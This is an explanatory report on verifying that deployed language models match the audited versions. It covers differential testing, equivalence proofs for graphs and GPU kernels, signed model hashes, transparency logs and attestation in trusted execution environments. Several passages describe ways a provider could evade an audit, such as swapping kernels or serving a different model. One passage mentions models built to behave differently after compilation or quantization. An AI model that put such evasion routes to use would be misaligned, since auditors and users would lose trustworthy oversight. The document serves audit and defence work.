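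A proof can also cover inputs that tests miss, such as a rare phrase. Some faults do not depend on the input. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie et al., 2026) describes a matrix-multiplication kernel of about 300 lines in which a single missing line lets one thread overwrite data that another thread is still reading. On a given GPU, the threads may happen to run in the right order every time, so the kernel can pass every test. NVIDIA's programming rules do not guarantee that order, and the threads could run in a different order on another chip.

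### Running both implementations on the same input

Differential testing means running two implementations on the same inputs and checking whether their outputs differ. Engineers already do this by hand. In about half of the cases that Gu and colleagues studied, developers had compared the faulty program with another one. Comparing the final outputs can reveal a fault but rarely locates it, so the developers also had to compare activations layer by layer.

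The layers do not line up neatly. Attention uses three sets of vectors, called queries, keys and values. Transformers computes them with three separate operations, while vLLM merges the three into one. Ekka, the tool that Gu and colleagues built, gives this matching work to a language model. The model pairs up the parts of the two programs and writes short pieces of code that join or reshape the recorded activations until they are comparable. For each pair, Ekka then calculates

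$$R=\frac{\lVert X_T-Y_R\rVert_2}{\lVert X_R-Y_R\rVert_2+\epsilon}$$

Here $X_T$ is the output of the program under test, $X_R$ is the reference's output at the same low precision, and $Y_R$ is the reference's output at full precision. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The denominator measures how much ordinary rounding changes the reference's output. If rounding changes it by 0.020 and the tested program's output differs from the full-precision result by 0.022, the ratio is 1.1. If the tested program's output differs by 0.2, the ratio is 10, and rounding is no longer a good explanation for the difference.

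In Ekka's tests, 99% of correct components had ratios below about 1.4, while the components with known bugs ranged from 3.1 to more than 1,000. An early error affects everything computed after it, so Ekka looks for the first component where the ratio rises and stays high. It ignores isolated spikes, which usually come from a mistake in matching the activations.

On 17 known bugs, Ekka included the faulty component among its three suspects in 80% of first attempts, and each diagnosis cost about $30. It also diagnosed four open bugs, and the developers confirmed all four. In one of them, vLLM had left out the marker that opens a sequence for Gemma 3. The first attempt to run Kimi K2 on vLLM had a similar bug, which left out the marker before the assistant's turn.

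Testing a compiler is harder because it must handle networks that nobody has written yet. A compiler might process every popular model correctly and still mishandle an unusual combination of operations. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) mentions two tools that generate test cases. NNSmith generates a wide variety of networks and checks whether implementations disagree on them. PolyJuice generates graphs that look different but compute the same function, so if their compiled versions disagree, the compiler has a bug.

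### Faults that depend on the batch

Two programs can agree on every prompt an auditor tries and still disagree in service. Zulkifli and colleagues describe a bug of this type in Transformers NeuronX, Amazon's software for running models on its own chips. One part of the program stored attention results in order of token and then request. The next part read them in order of request and then token. Suppose requests A and B have two tokens each:

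| | First row | Second row | Third row | Fourth row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result actually stored | A, token 1 | B, token 1 | A, token 2 | B, token 2 |
| Result the next step expected | A, token 1 | A, token 2 | B, token 1 | B, token 2 |

Each customer's answer would depend partly on the other's text. With only one request in the batch, the two orders are identical and the program is correct. An auditor who sent prompts one at a time through both implementations would therefore find that they agreed perfectly at every layer, however many prompts they tried.

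Anthropic's approximate top-k fault in 2025 was even harder to catch because turning on debugging tools could change whether it appeared. Layer-by-layer comparison requires adding recording code to the program, which could make such a fault disappear during the test. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that Ekka is poorly suited to concurrency bugs. They left four bugs out of their benchmark because reproducing them required old software versions or very specific combinations of simultaneous requests and sequence lengths.

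A better test varies the batch as well as the prompt. But a server that accepts up to 256 requests at a time, each up to 100,000 tokens long, can form far more batches than anyone could test.

### Proving one compilation at a time

The obvious alternative is to prove that the compiler is correct, but compilers are huge and change constantly. In 1998 Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed *translation validation*, which leaves the compiler unproved and checks each of its outputs. After every compilation, a separate program, the validator, compares the input program $P$ with the output program $Q$ and tries to prove

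$$\forall x:\; P(x)=Q(x)$$

A compiler with bugs is then acceptable, provided that the validator rejects the bad results.

Many validators use an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, to search for an $x$ with $P(x)\neq Q(x)$. For example, a compiler might replace $ac+bc$ with $(a+b)c$ to save a multiplication. The solver searches for real numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ that make the two expressions unequal and proves that there are none, so a single proof covers infinitely many inputs. If the compiler had produced $(a+b)+c$ by mistake, the solver would have returned values for which the expressions differ. In 2022, Seongwon Bang, Seunghyeon Nam and colleagues applied this approach to MLIR, a toolkit that many machine-learning compilers rely on.

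A validator also has to decide what to assume about arithmetic. Most recent checkers treat the numbers as exact reals, so that regrouping a sum makes no difference. They do this because standard GPU optimizations regroup sums, and Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* that two other approaches fail on such optimizations. Treating multiplication and addition as black boxes that always return the same output for the same inputs gives the validator no way to justify the regrouping, while modelling floating-point rounding exactly makes the two versions differ in their last digits.

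A solver that works on individual numbers is also too slow for large models. According to Zulkifli and colleagues, TrainVerify, an earlier checker that uses a solver throughout, takes days on the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Most of that work is unnecessary because long stretches of the two graphs are identical. Newer tools focus on the parts that differ.

### GPT-2 in two programs

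*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, March 2026) presents Emerge, a checker that compares a model in Transformers with the same model in vLLM. Emerge captures both computation graphs and combines them in an *e-graph*, a data structure that groups expressions into classes, where each class holds expressions the tool has accepted as equal. If the outputs of the two programs end up in the same class, Emerge declares the programs equivalent.

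Zhan and colleagues illustrate this with part of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Emerge first matches the two programs' inputs. The token numbers and the table of embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens, are the same in both programs, so they match immediately. One weight matrix does not, because one program stores it with the rows and columns swapped relative to the other. Emerge compares the loaded numbers under a few rearrangements and finds that one matrix is the transpose of the other.

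It then works forward through the graphs. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, then $f(a)$ and $f(b)$ are equal too, so identical operations on matched inputs fall into the same class automatically. This matches the embedding step, an addition and a normalization.

At the next step the programs use different operations. Transformers calls one named `addmm`, and vLLM calls one named `linear`:

$$\mathrm{addmm}(b,a,c)=b+ac,\qquad \mathrm{linear}(a,W,b)=aW^{\top}+b$$

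If $W$ is the transpose of $c$, the second expression becomes $a(c^{\top})^{\top}+b=ac+b$, the same as the first. A *rewrite rule* records this:

$$\mathrm{linear}(a,\mathrm{transpose}(c),b)\;\Longleftrightarrow\;\mathrm{addmm}(b,a,c)$$

Earlier checkers needed people to write such rules in advance, but Emerge finds them itself. It detects that the two operations gave matching values when the programs ran, traces both back to inputs they share, and proposes the most general rule that fits. In this example $a$ was the output of a normalization, but the rule holds for any $a$, so Emerge can reuse it in every later layer.

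A coincidence could produce a false rule, so Emerge checks each rule before using it. An SMT solver proves the rules that involve only simple arithmetic or rearrangement, such as the rule that splitting a 1,536-wide tensor (an array of numbers) into pieces 512 wide is the same as splitting it into three equal pieces. For heavier operations, Emerge runs both sides of the rule on random inputs and compares the outputs. It tests the `addmm` rule this way, although a line of algebra would prove it.

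Random tests matter more for attention, where the two programs differ most. Transformers performs several operations that are visible in the graph, while vLLM calls a single fused kernel whose inner workings are not. Emerge cannot analyse those inner workings, so it can only test the kernel on random inputs.

Emerge accepted the two implementations as equivalent for models from five families. The slowest check, on a Mistral model with 12 billion parameters, took just under six minutes. Emerge used 86 rules across the five models, counting a rule again for each model that needed it. The solver proved 64 of them, and the other 22 passed random tests. Zhan and colleagues found no case in which a tested rule led to a wrong verdict, but a single wrong rule could make the verdict for a whole model wrong. The tested rules cover the fused kernels, so the evidence is weakest in an area where mistakes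 are common. Kernels accounted for about a quarter of the causes of silent errors in Gu and colleagues' survey.

Emerge also detected 10 of 13 known bugs and identified the exact operation at fault in six cases. TTrace, which compares recorded activations within a tolerance, detected seven. Two of the three bugs that Emerge missed were in parts of the program that the test inputs never activated, and the third depended on how the software loaded the weights. Emerge learns its rules from running the programs, so, like ordinary testing, it can miss bugs in code that the test inputs don't reach. In a mixture-of-experts model, for instance, it learns no rules for an expert that no test input activates.

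Emerge also found eight new issues, all of which developers confirmed. One concerned Qwen1, an older Alibaba model, which adjusts its attention when the input is longer than its basic context window. vLLM had omitted this adjustment. Comparing the two programs on short prompts would have shown no difference, but results from a study of long documents might not have applied to the served model.

The research library, Transformers, also had an issue with GPT-2 that vLLM shared. Under some fast attention kernels, both ignored a setting that controls how the model scales its attention scores. Because they made the same mistake, a comparison between them would pass. That is tolerable if the auditor only wants to know whether the analysed and served models match, but it is a serious problem if the auditor also assumes that either of them is the model its developer trained.

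### Many chips, single kernels and custom accelerators

Emerge compares programs at the level of whole operations. Other checkers deal with the later steps, in which software divides the operations among chips and turns them into machine instructions.

Zulkifli and colleagues' tool, Scalify, compares a model's computation graph for one chip with its graph for several. In exact arithmetic, adding the partial sums from several chips gives the same matrix product as computing it on one chip, so Scalify can use this equality as a rewrite rule. It tracks whether each chip holds a slice of a tensor, a full copy or a partial sum. If the program doesn't add the partial sums, Scalify flags the next operation that uses one of them as the total.

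Scalify checked the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, divided among 32 processor cores, in 2 minutes 37 seconds on an ordinary computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. It can do this partly because it analyses whole tensors, so their size hardly matters. A large model also repeats nearly the same layer many times, and Scalify reuses its analysis of one layer for identical ones. It detected 17 of 19 old bugs that Zulkifli and colleagues recreated, along with five new ones in Amazon's software. The two it missed arose outside the step that produces the graph.

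Scalify is sound but not complete, meaning that it should never accept a wrong graph but may fail to verify a correct one. Auditors would generally prefer this to the reverse, since a failed check leads to an investigation and a false assurance does not. However, soundness depends on the 25 general rules the researchers wrote by hand.

A correct graph can still run on a faulty kernel. Driscoll and colleagues' checker, Volta, which first appeared in November 2025, compares two kernels in PTX, the lowest-level GPU language that NVIDIA documents. It runs each kernel with symbols in place of numbers, so every output is a formula, and then checks whether the two kernels' formulas are equal.

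The softmax step in attention shows why this needs some algebra. It converts scores $x_1,x_2,\dots$ into weights that add up to one. A simple kernel divides each $e^{x_i}$ by the sum of them all. FlashAttention, a widely used fast method, keeps a running maximum and subtracts it from the scores to avoid enormous numbers. With two scores and a maximum $M$, its formula for the first weight reduces to the simple one:

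$$\frac{e^{x_1-M}}{e^{x_1-M}+e^{x_2-M}}=\frac{e^{-M}e^{x_1}}{e^{-M}(e^{x_1}+e^{x_2})}=\frac{e^{x_1}}{e^{x_1}+e^{x_2}}$$

Volta performs this kind of simplification on much longer formulas. For one attention head with 512 keys, it compared each FlashAttention kernel with a simple version in under three minutes. Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, did not solve the same formulas.

Volta also looks for data races, in which two threads use the same memory and nothing fixes which goes first. If it finds none, a theorem guarantees that the kernel computes the same formula whatever order the threads run in. Volta rejected three of the seven kernels in a well-known NVIDIA tutorial because it found data races in them. Those kernels rely on threads running in step, which NVIDIA's newer software no longer guarantees. Volta also verified a convolution kernel written by a language model and three matrix-multiplication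 kernels by Claude Code. Such checks will become more important as AI systems write more of the kernels in service, since people cannot review them all.

Volta cannot check much of a real model. It does not support square roots, which RMSNorm needs, or the asynchronous operations in some newer kernels. It also cannot check top-k kernels, because their next step depends on the data. For the kernels it can check, it compares only the first block of threads and assumes that the others behave the same way.

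LARK, from November 2026, addresses part of this problem by having AI agents write proofs that Lean, a proof checker, verifies step by step. An agent's mistake therefore produces a failed proof rather than a false theorem. LARK first shows that the kernel has no data races. An agent then reorganises the kernel's long list of instructions into loops and segments, and proves that the reorganised version does the same thing. Finally, agents prove that the segments together compute what the PyTorch specification requires.

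The researchers tried LARK on ten kernels from vLLM, SGLang and other open projects, including several for RMSNorm. It verified nine and rejected the tenth, a softmax kernel, because one thread reads a memory cell while another may be writing to it. The kernel discards the value it reads, so the race is harmless and no test would detect it. LARK also rejected all 42 kernels that the researchers had deliberately broken.

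These proofs take a lot of compute. For each of the nine verified kernels, the agents read between 63 million and 529 million tokens. The theorems are also strictly about adapted versions of the kernels, because LARK could not process the originals without small changes. Nine of the ten adapted versions differed in meaning from the originals, for example by treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one.

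Some specialised chips can perform a whole layer of a model with one command. A compiler for such a chip needs a mapping from the mathematical operation to that command. *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (Gaonkar, He and colleagues, 2026) presents Bolt, a tool for verifying these mappings. A user rearranges the loops in the software description until they match those in the hardware and states which numbers in the software correspond to which in the hardware. A solver then does the rest of the verification.

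Bolt was applied to two open-source accelerators, one for speech recognition and one for convolutions. For a layer with 32 inputs and 32 outputs, the solver needed about five hours. With 64 of each, it reached its six-hour limit without an answer. Layers in large language models have thousands of each. Bolt also requires a formal description of the hardware, which Gaonkar and colleagues could find for only three machine-learning accelerators.

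| Checker | What it compares | Largest case described | Strength of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerge (Zhan and colleagues) | Transformers and vLLM graphs | 12-billion-parameter model, 350 seconds | 64 of 86 rules proved, 22 tested at random |
| Scalify (Zulkifli and colleagues) | One-chip and many-chip graphs | 405-billion-parameter model, 157 seconds | Proof, if the handwritten rules are correct |
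| Volta (Driscoll and colleagues) | Two GPU kernels | One attention head, about 160 seconds | Proof over exact reals for one block of threads |
| LARK (Zhang and colleagues) | A GPU kernel and its PyTorch specification | Nine adapted production kernels | Lean proof over exact reals |
| Bolt (Gaonkar and colleagues) | An operation and an accelerator command | 32-by-32 layer, about five hours | Proof for fixed sizes, with the chip's arithmetic left undefined |

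In principle, these results could be combined to cover every step from research code to the chip, but at present they do not connect. Emerge checks graphs from PyTorch, Scalify checks graphs for Amazon's chips, and Volta checks code for NVIDIA's. Somebody would still have to prove that the operation at the end of one check is the same as the operation at the start of the next.

### Exact numbers and rounded ones

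Treating numbers as exact helps auditors because a test that allows for rounding may also miss a small mistake in the program. Driscoll and colleagues give the example of an optimized kernel that leaves out a clipping step that limits extreme values. The results would look fine on many test inputs, but the model would be less accurate overall. A proof over exact numbers rejects that kernel without requiring a choice of tolerance.

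But real chips round, and two formulas that are equal on paper can behave very differently. For example, Volta proves two softmax kernels equivalent, but they can give different results when the scores are 100 and 99 and the chip uses 32-bit numbers, which can't exceed about $3.4\times10^{38}$. In the simple kernel, $e^{100}$ is about $2.7\times10^{43}$, so it overflows to infinity, and the kernel then divides infinity by infinity and returns "not a number". The FlashAttention kernel subtracts 100 from both scores first and correctly returns 0.73 and 0.27. If an auditor's software used the first kernel and the provider's used the second, their outputs would disagree on these scores even though the proof was valid.

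Such problems are not rare. Gu and colleagues attributed about 19% of the causes in their survey purely to numerical precision, with no mistake in the program's logic. In one case, vLLM kept a running total in a 16-bit format and rounding errors accumulated, which a checker that assumes exact arithmetic would have missed.

The tools handle rounding and number formats differently. LARK does not cover rounding, overflow or quantization, and leaves them to a separate numerical test. Volta treats a conversion between number formats as leaving the values unchanged. Bolt treats an accelerator's special arithmetic as black boxes, so it can show that software and hardware apply the same operations to the same numbers, but not that those operations are accurate. Scalify compares the formats named in the two graphs, but doesn't calculate how much error a mismatch causes. It found a known bug in which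 chips exchanged results in the wrong 16-bit format, and a new one in which the compiler had introduced an inconsistency.

Driscoll and colleagues doubt that proving an upper limit on the rounding error would help, because contrived inputs can make the error from regrouping a long sum enormous, and a limit that covers them would be of little use for ordinary inputs. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) instead proves kernels equivalent over floating-point values, under explicitly stated assumptions. It reports faulty AI-written kernels that pass both ordinary tests and proofs over real numbers or integers. So far this method covers basic neural-network kernels, and an aggressively optimized kernel that regroups its sums would seldom be exactly equal to its reference.

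Quantized weights are a more basic obstacle. A 4-bit copy of a model contains different numbers from the 16-bit original, so it computes a different function even with exact arithmetic, and the two can't be proved equivalent. Equivalence checking can show that two programs treat the same 4-bit weights alike, but not that an audit of the original applies to the 4-bit copy. This is also a security concern, since researchers have built models that behave differently after compilation or quantization.

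### What the checked program leaves out

These tools examine a graph that generally starts with tokens and ends with logits. The chat template is applied before the graph, the sampler runs after it, and the router that picks a server is a separate program. About half of the causes that Gu and colleagues counted were in the model's code or its kernels, where graph and kernel checkers could look for them. Another 31% were in the surrounding serving software.

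Most of these tools would have missed Anthropic's approximate top-k fault. It arose in the sampler's top-k operation, which is a kind of operation that Volta excludes. It also depended on the batch size, and a proof that covers every possible value in a tensor may still cover only one tensor size. Volta and Bolt require fixed sizes, and LARK fixes the number and arrangement of threads. A provider whose software switches kernels with load would need a proof for each kernel and each size it uses.

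Auditors also need access to the code. NVIDIA does not publish the source of cuBLAS, its library for matrix multiplication. Even when a kernel's PTX is available, NVIDIA's software translates it again before the chip runs it, and Volta's proof does not cover that translation. However, Scalify, Volta and LARK do not need the values of the weights, so a company could let an auditor check its serving code without handing over the weights, although the graph would reveal the architecture.

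LARK's certificates suit this arrangement particularly well. The provider can run the long search for a proof, and the auditor can recheck the finished proof in Lean without trusting the provider or the agents that wrote it. The auditor still has to accept a fixed list of assumptions, including LARK's model of how a GPU behaves and its translation of the PyTorch specification into Lean, which was written by an agent and is supported only by tests.

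Each of these proofs applies to a particular file. A provider could submit one kernel for verification and run another, or update the kernel later. So the auditor also needs evidence that the verified program is the one running on the chips, which hardware attestation is meant to supply.

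## The view that hardware should attest which weights are running

Supporters of attestation think the hardware should report which model is in service, so that auditors don't have to infer it from the model's answers, as they do with testing and replay. A hash identifies a set of weights exactly, and some processors can sign a statement of the software and data they have loaded. An auditor who noted the hash of the analysed model would then only need to compare it with the hash in the signed statement.

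Hardware attestation would avoid several weaknesses of the statistical methods. Cai and colleagues could barely tell 8-bit copies of a model from the original by their output, but the files have different hashes. A matching hash also shows that the served weights contain the same backdoors as the analysed ones, even if those backdoors rarely affect the output. The provider can show that the hashes match without revealing the weights, so the method suits closed models.

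### What changes a hash

The usual hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit value, normally written as 64 characters. Even a one-bit change to the file gives a very different value. The letters "a" and "c" are stored with a one-bit difference, but their SHA-256 values begin with ca978112 and 2e7d2c03. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same value, so a provider could not adjust a cheaper model until its hash matched that of the audited model.

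However, a hash shows that something has changed but not whether the change matters. A large model usually comes as a folder of files. Under the specification that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released in June 2025, the developer signs a list of all the files. The list can include configuration files and the tokenizer as well as the weights (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). Each entry pairs a file's path with its hash, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. If a provider splits a 100-gigabyte file in two so that it loads faster, every weight stays the same, but the check fails because two unlisted files have replaced the listed one.

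| What the provider changes | Effect on the weights | Check against the signed list |
|---|---|---|
| One bit of one weight | One number changes, perhaps imperceptibly | Fails |
| Splits one weights file into two | None | Fails |
| A line in the tokenizer's settings | None | Fails |
| Replaces the weights with a 4-bit copy | Nearly every number changes | Fails |
| Installs a faulty kernel on the server | None | Passes |

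A provider that serves the developer's files unchanged can rely on the developer's signature. If the provider compresses or rearranges the files, it needs a new list of hashes, and somebody has to show that the new files came from the originals.

### Signing and publishing the hash

The developer signs the list with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The chipmaker NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

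A signature alone would not stop a developer from signing two models, giving one to the auditor and serving the other. A *transparency log*, a public list that allows entries to be added but not removed, makes this harder to hide. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, uses such a log, and its paper *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the procedure. The training software obtains a certificate that links it to the developer's identity and is valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then stores the certificate and the signature in the log.

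Anyone can check that the log contains an entry without downloading the whole log. The log's operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree, hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains. In a log with a million entries, about 20 neighbouring hashes are enough to recompute that final hash from any one entry. If the entry or any of the neighbouring hashes were false, the recomputed hash would not match the original.

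Showing different users different models would be visible in a public log, provided that someone reads it. Google, which helped develop the signing software, overstated this protection in April 2025 when it wrote that a log makes such deception impossible. Google also assumes that nobody has compromised the computers that trained the model, since a sabotaged model with a valid signature would still pass verification.

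Signing covers files in storage. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Sharif points out that Sigstore's signatures do not cover a model's outputs. A provider could download the signed files, verify them, and then serve a different model.

### From stored files to a running server

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to close this gap. The hardware isolates part of a machine, or a whole virtual machine, and encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter it. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a similar mode and can exchange encrypted data with a TEE on the CPU.

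As the TEE starts, the hardware measures each piece of software before running it. It keeps a running hash in a special register $R$ and combines it with the hash of each new component $c_i$:

$$R_i = H\big(R_{i-1}\,\Vert\,H(c_i)\big)$$

Here $\Vert$ means joining two strings. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value. If someone modifies the operating system's kernel (its core program, unrelated to the GPU kernels that carry out a model's operations), the final value will differ from the approved one, whatever the machine loads afterwards.

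The processor then signs the measurement with a secret key that it never releases. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the attestation as a signature over the hash of the code and a *nonce*, a random number that the person checking has just chosen. Services that also encrypt the user's prompt include a public key $pk$ created inside the TEE:

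$$\sigma=\mathrm{Sign}_{sk}\big(R,\ \text{nonce},\ H(pk)\big)$$

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for the recipient of an attestation. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer, the measurement must match a trusted reference value, and the nonce must be the one the recipient just sent. Without the nonce, a provider could change the model and keep replaying an attestation recorded before the change.

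The public key is just as important for a served model, because without it a provider could run the audited model on one server, show everyone that server's attestation, and send their prompts to a different machine. If the user's software encrypts the prompt with $pk$, only the TEE that produced the attestation can read it.

The attestation described so far measures only what the TEE contained when it started, but the weights usually load later from a disk. Tinfoil, a company that sells attested access to models, has published a method that covers the weights too (Tinfoil, 2026). It divides them into 4,096-byte blocks and builds a Merkle tree over the blocks, with 128 hashes in each group. A 140-gigabyte model has about 34 million blocks, which four levels of hashes reduce to one 32-byte value. Tinfoil puts this value in the kernel's start-up settings, which the hardware measures, so the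 TEE commits to the weights before it loads any of them.

The kernel enforces the commitment through dm-verity, a standard Linux component. Whenever the serving program reads a block, dm-verity recomputes the hashes from that block up to the top of the tree. If a single bit is wrong, the program gets an error instead of the data. This also prevents an operator from swapping the files after a signature check but before loading. The hashes add about 0.8% to the size of the files, and on a fast disk the weights take about 80% longer to load. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, the model runs at full speed, but dm-verity no longer checks them. The guarantee then depends on the TEE's isolation and on the measured software not changing the weights.

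### Linking an audit result to a later answer

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use the model's hash to connect an audit with the answers that users receive later. In their design the provider wants to keep its weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that nobody can prepare the model for them. Both check the TEE's attestation and then send it their files in encrypted form. The TEE runs the auditor's code on the model and produces a single overall result $r$. It signs a record that contains the software measurement $R$ and the hashes of the model $M$ and the audit code and data $D$, and publishes the record in a transparency log:

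$$A_{\text{audit}}=\mathrm{Sign}\big(R,\ H(M),\ H(D),\ r\big)$$

When the model goes into service, a new TEE downloads this record, hashes the weights that the provider loads, and shuts down if the two hashes differ. The user sends an encrypted prompt $p$ and gets back the answer $x$ with a second record:

$$A_{\text{answer}}=\mathrm{Sign}\big(R',\ H(M),\ p,\ x,\ r\big)$$

The two records share $H(M)$, so the user knows the model that answered is the one that scored $r$. A user who received a dangerous answer could take the second record to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something. The scheme would also catch honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

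The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, which required the model to run on a CPU. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared it with the same model on ordinary machines.

| | CPU with a TEE | CPU without a TEE | GPU without a TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the weights | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
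| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At this speed, an audit that generated 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours. Schnabl and colleagues report that it costs 21.7 times as much as using a GPU, but that ratio matches their CPU run without a TEE. With the TEE, their prices give a ratio of about 48. Most of the extra cost comes from using a CPU, and they estimate that a GPU with TEE support could reduce the overhead to about five times.

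Nitro Enclaves did not have enough memory for the full-precision model, so the prototype used a 4-bit copy. In the design for such cases, the provider first sends the full model $M$ to a TEE, which quantizes it, hashes both versions, and signs a statement that the copy $M_q$ came from $M$. The auditor then tests $M_q$. Schnabl and colleagues argue that the provider can put $M$ into service and rely on the test of $M_q$ as "a valid approximation".

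The attestation proves where the copy came from, but not that the two versions behave alike. In the prototype, MMLU accuracy was 7.5 points lower for the 4-bit copy in the TEE than for the 16-bit model on the GPU, although the serving software and context length also differed. The toxicity test could detect only a large difference, because the rates of 2.4% and 2.6% on 500 prompts amount to 12 and 13 toxic answers. The signed link is more useful in the reverse case, when the auditor has studied the full model and the provider serves the quantized copy, because it at least rules out a copy of some other model.

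### Checking parts of a large model

Many models are too big for the TEEs that are widely available. The machines used in *Trusting What You Cannot See* limited a TEE to 16 gigabytes. The paper presents AFTUNE, a system that leaves the model on ordinary GPUs and uses the TEE only for spot checks. AFTUNE covers both fine-tuning and everyday use, so a customer who pays for a customised model can check that the provider trained it as agreed and is serving the result.

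The provider first publishes the hash of the base model. It then divides the training run into a grid of blocks, each covering a few consecutive layers for a few consecutive training steps. For each block the provider stores the values that enter and leave it, along with the weights at the start and end, and sends the customer their hashes. The customer chooses which blocks to check only after the provider has committed to all of these.

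For each chosen block, a TEE loads the stored values and confirms that they match the hashes. It then repeats the calculation and compares its result $\hat y$ with the recorded result $y$. The block passes if the relative difference is within a tolerance:

$$\frac{\lVert \hat y-y\rVert_2}{\lVert y\rVert_2}\le\tau$$

The hashes count as evidence even though the provider computes them, because the output of one block is the input of the next and both must match the same hash. A provider that falsifies one block must either leave a visible error there or falsify the neighbouring blocks too. The chain ends at the published base model and the customer's own training data, which the provider cannot choose freely.

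After training, the provider records the activations between groups of layers for each request, so the customer can check individual answers in the same way. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, or eight groups of four. If the provider ran a different model throughout, checking any one group should reveal the substitution. If the provider altered only one group, checking one group at random would find the alteration one time in eight. If the alteration affected every request, 35 independent checks would have a 99% chance of finding it.

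The overhead looks manageable. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B, training took 11–36% longer, and answering a request took 4–15% longer. Each request added about 0.8 to 4 megabytes of records, and the TEE took 6 to 27 seconds to check one group of layers. Training needs far more storage. The records for 2,048 Qwen3-14B training examples filled 179 to 304 gigabytes, depending on block size.

Precision is the more serious problem. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, differences between the GPU and the TEE that arose without tampering were often as large as the smallest deliberate change that could alter an answer, so no tolerance could separate the two. *Trusting What You Cannot See* therefore recommends at least 32-bit numbers for checking requests. But its experiments used bfloat16 by default, so the reported overheads may not apply to the recommended setting. Switching to 32 bits would also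 slow commercial services considerably.

### Services that offer attestation

A few companies now sell access to models with attestation included. What follows about Tinfoil and Cohere comes from their own documentation.

Tinfoil tells customers to compare the hash in each attestation with one they calculate themselves. For an open model, anyone can download the same version from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, run Tinfoil's open-source packaging program, and check that it produces the same hash. For a private model, outsiders can't recompute the hash, but they can see whether it changes. An auditor with access to the private weights could record the hash during the audit and give it to users, who would not need to see the weights.

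The Canadian company Cohere offers Model Vault Encrypted, which runs models in TEEs. According to Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment*, a program on the customer's side requests the attestation before it sends any data. It checks that the evidence is genuine and recent, that the measured software matches an approved policy, and that the encryption key belongs to the TEE. If any check fails, it does not connect. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the customer's program examines the evidence itself on AMD processors, while on Intel processors it relies on a signed verdict from the Intel Trust Authority service.

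Cohere also displays a green shield in its web app, but warns customers not to treat it as proof, because nothing connects the display to the server that handled a particular request. Auditors should likewise not treat any provider's dashboard as proof without such a connection.

Cohere's list of measured items includes the firmware, the operating system, the containers that hold the serving software, and the GPU's firmware, but not a separate hash of the weights. A container policy might fix the weights indirectly, but a customer could not tell from this list which model file the server had loaded. Tinfoil's attestation is therefore more useful for matching an audit to a served model.

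### What the large laboratories attest

Several of the largest technology companies run attested systems, mainly to convince users that nobody can read their prompts. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) discusses designs from Apple, WhatsApp and Google that are already in production. In Google's announcement *Verifiable, private AI*, Lugani and Narjala (2026) report that Apple's Private Cloud Compute now also runs on Google's servers, with TEEs on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Outsiders can check some systems more fully than others. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open alternative, describes the security and privacy assurances of Google's Private AI Compute as difficult to verify.

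Anthropic's public documents do not describe a service that lets customers check which Claude weights answered them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out design principles for keeping prompts and weights secret. In the design, a key-management service releases the key that decrypts the weights only to a TEE that presents the right attestation. The program inside the TEE is a general-purpose loader that can run many different models, so its measurement would show that the approved loader was running but not which model it had loaded. Anthropic could add a hash of the weights, as Tinfoil does, but secrecy does not require one.

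OpenAI does not appear to offer such a check either. In December 2025, a LessWrong post titled *private ai clouds are the future of inference* gave a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. These would help auditors only if the companies included the weights in the measurement and told auditors the reference value.

Size and secrecy are two reasons for the delay. Gloria Z notes that frontier models are too large for a single TEE and that companies want auditors to check their software without learning proprietary techniques. A provider that uses several kinds of chip also needs attestation on each, and *Trusting What You Cannot See* calls support on accelerators other than CPUs inconsistent. Commercial pressure may help, since companies need to solve the same problems to sell private services.

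### What an attestation leaves out

Bicakci writes that attestation can show that the correct model processed the unmodified input, but not that the model made a good decision. Attestation also does not show that the chip calculated the answer correctly. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists vulnerable serving code among the things its confidential computing does not protect against.

Attestation would probably not have flagged any of Anthropic's three faults in 2025. Anthropic had deployed the software and server configurations involved itself, so their measurements would have been on the approved list. Signed records might have helped afterwards by showing which configuration produced each answer.

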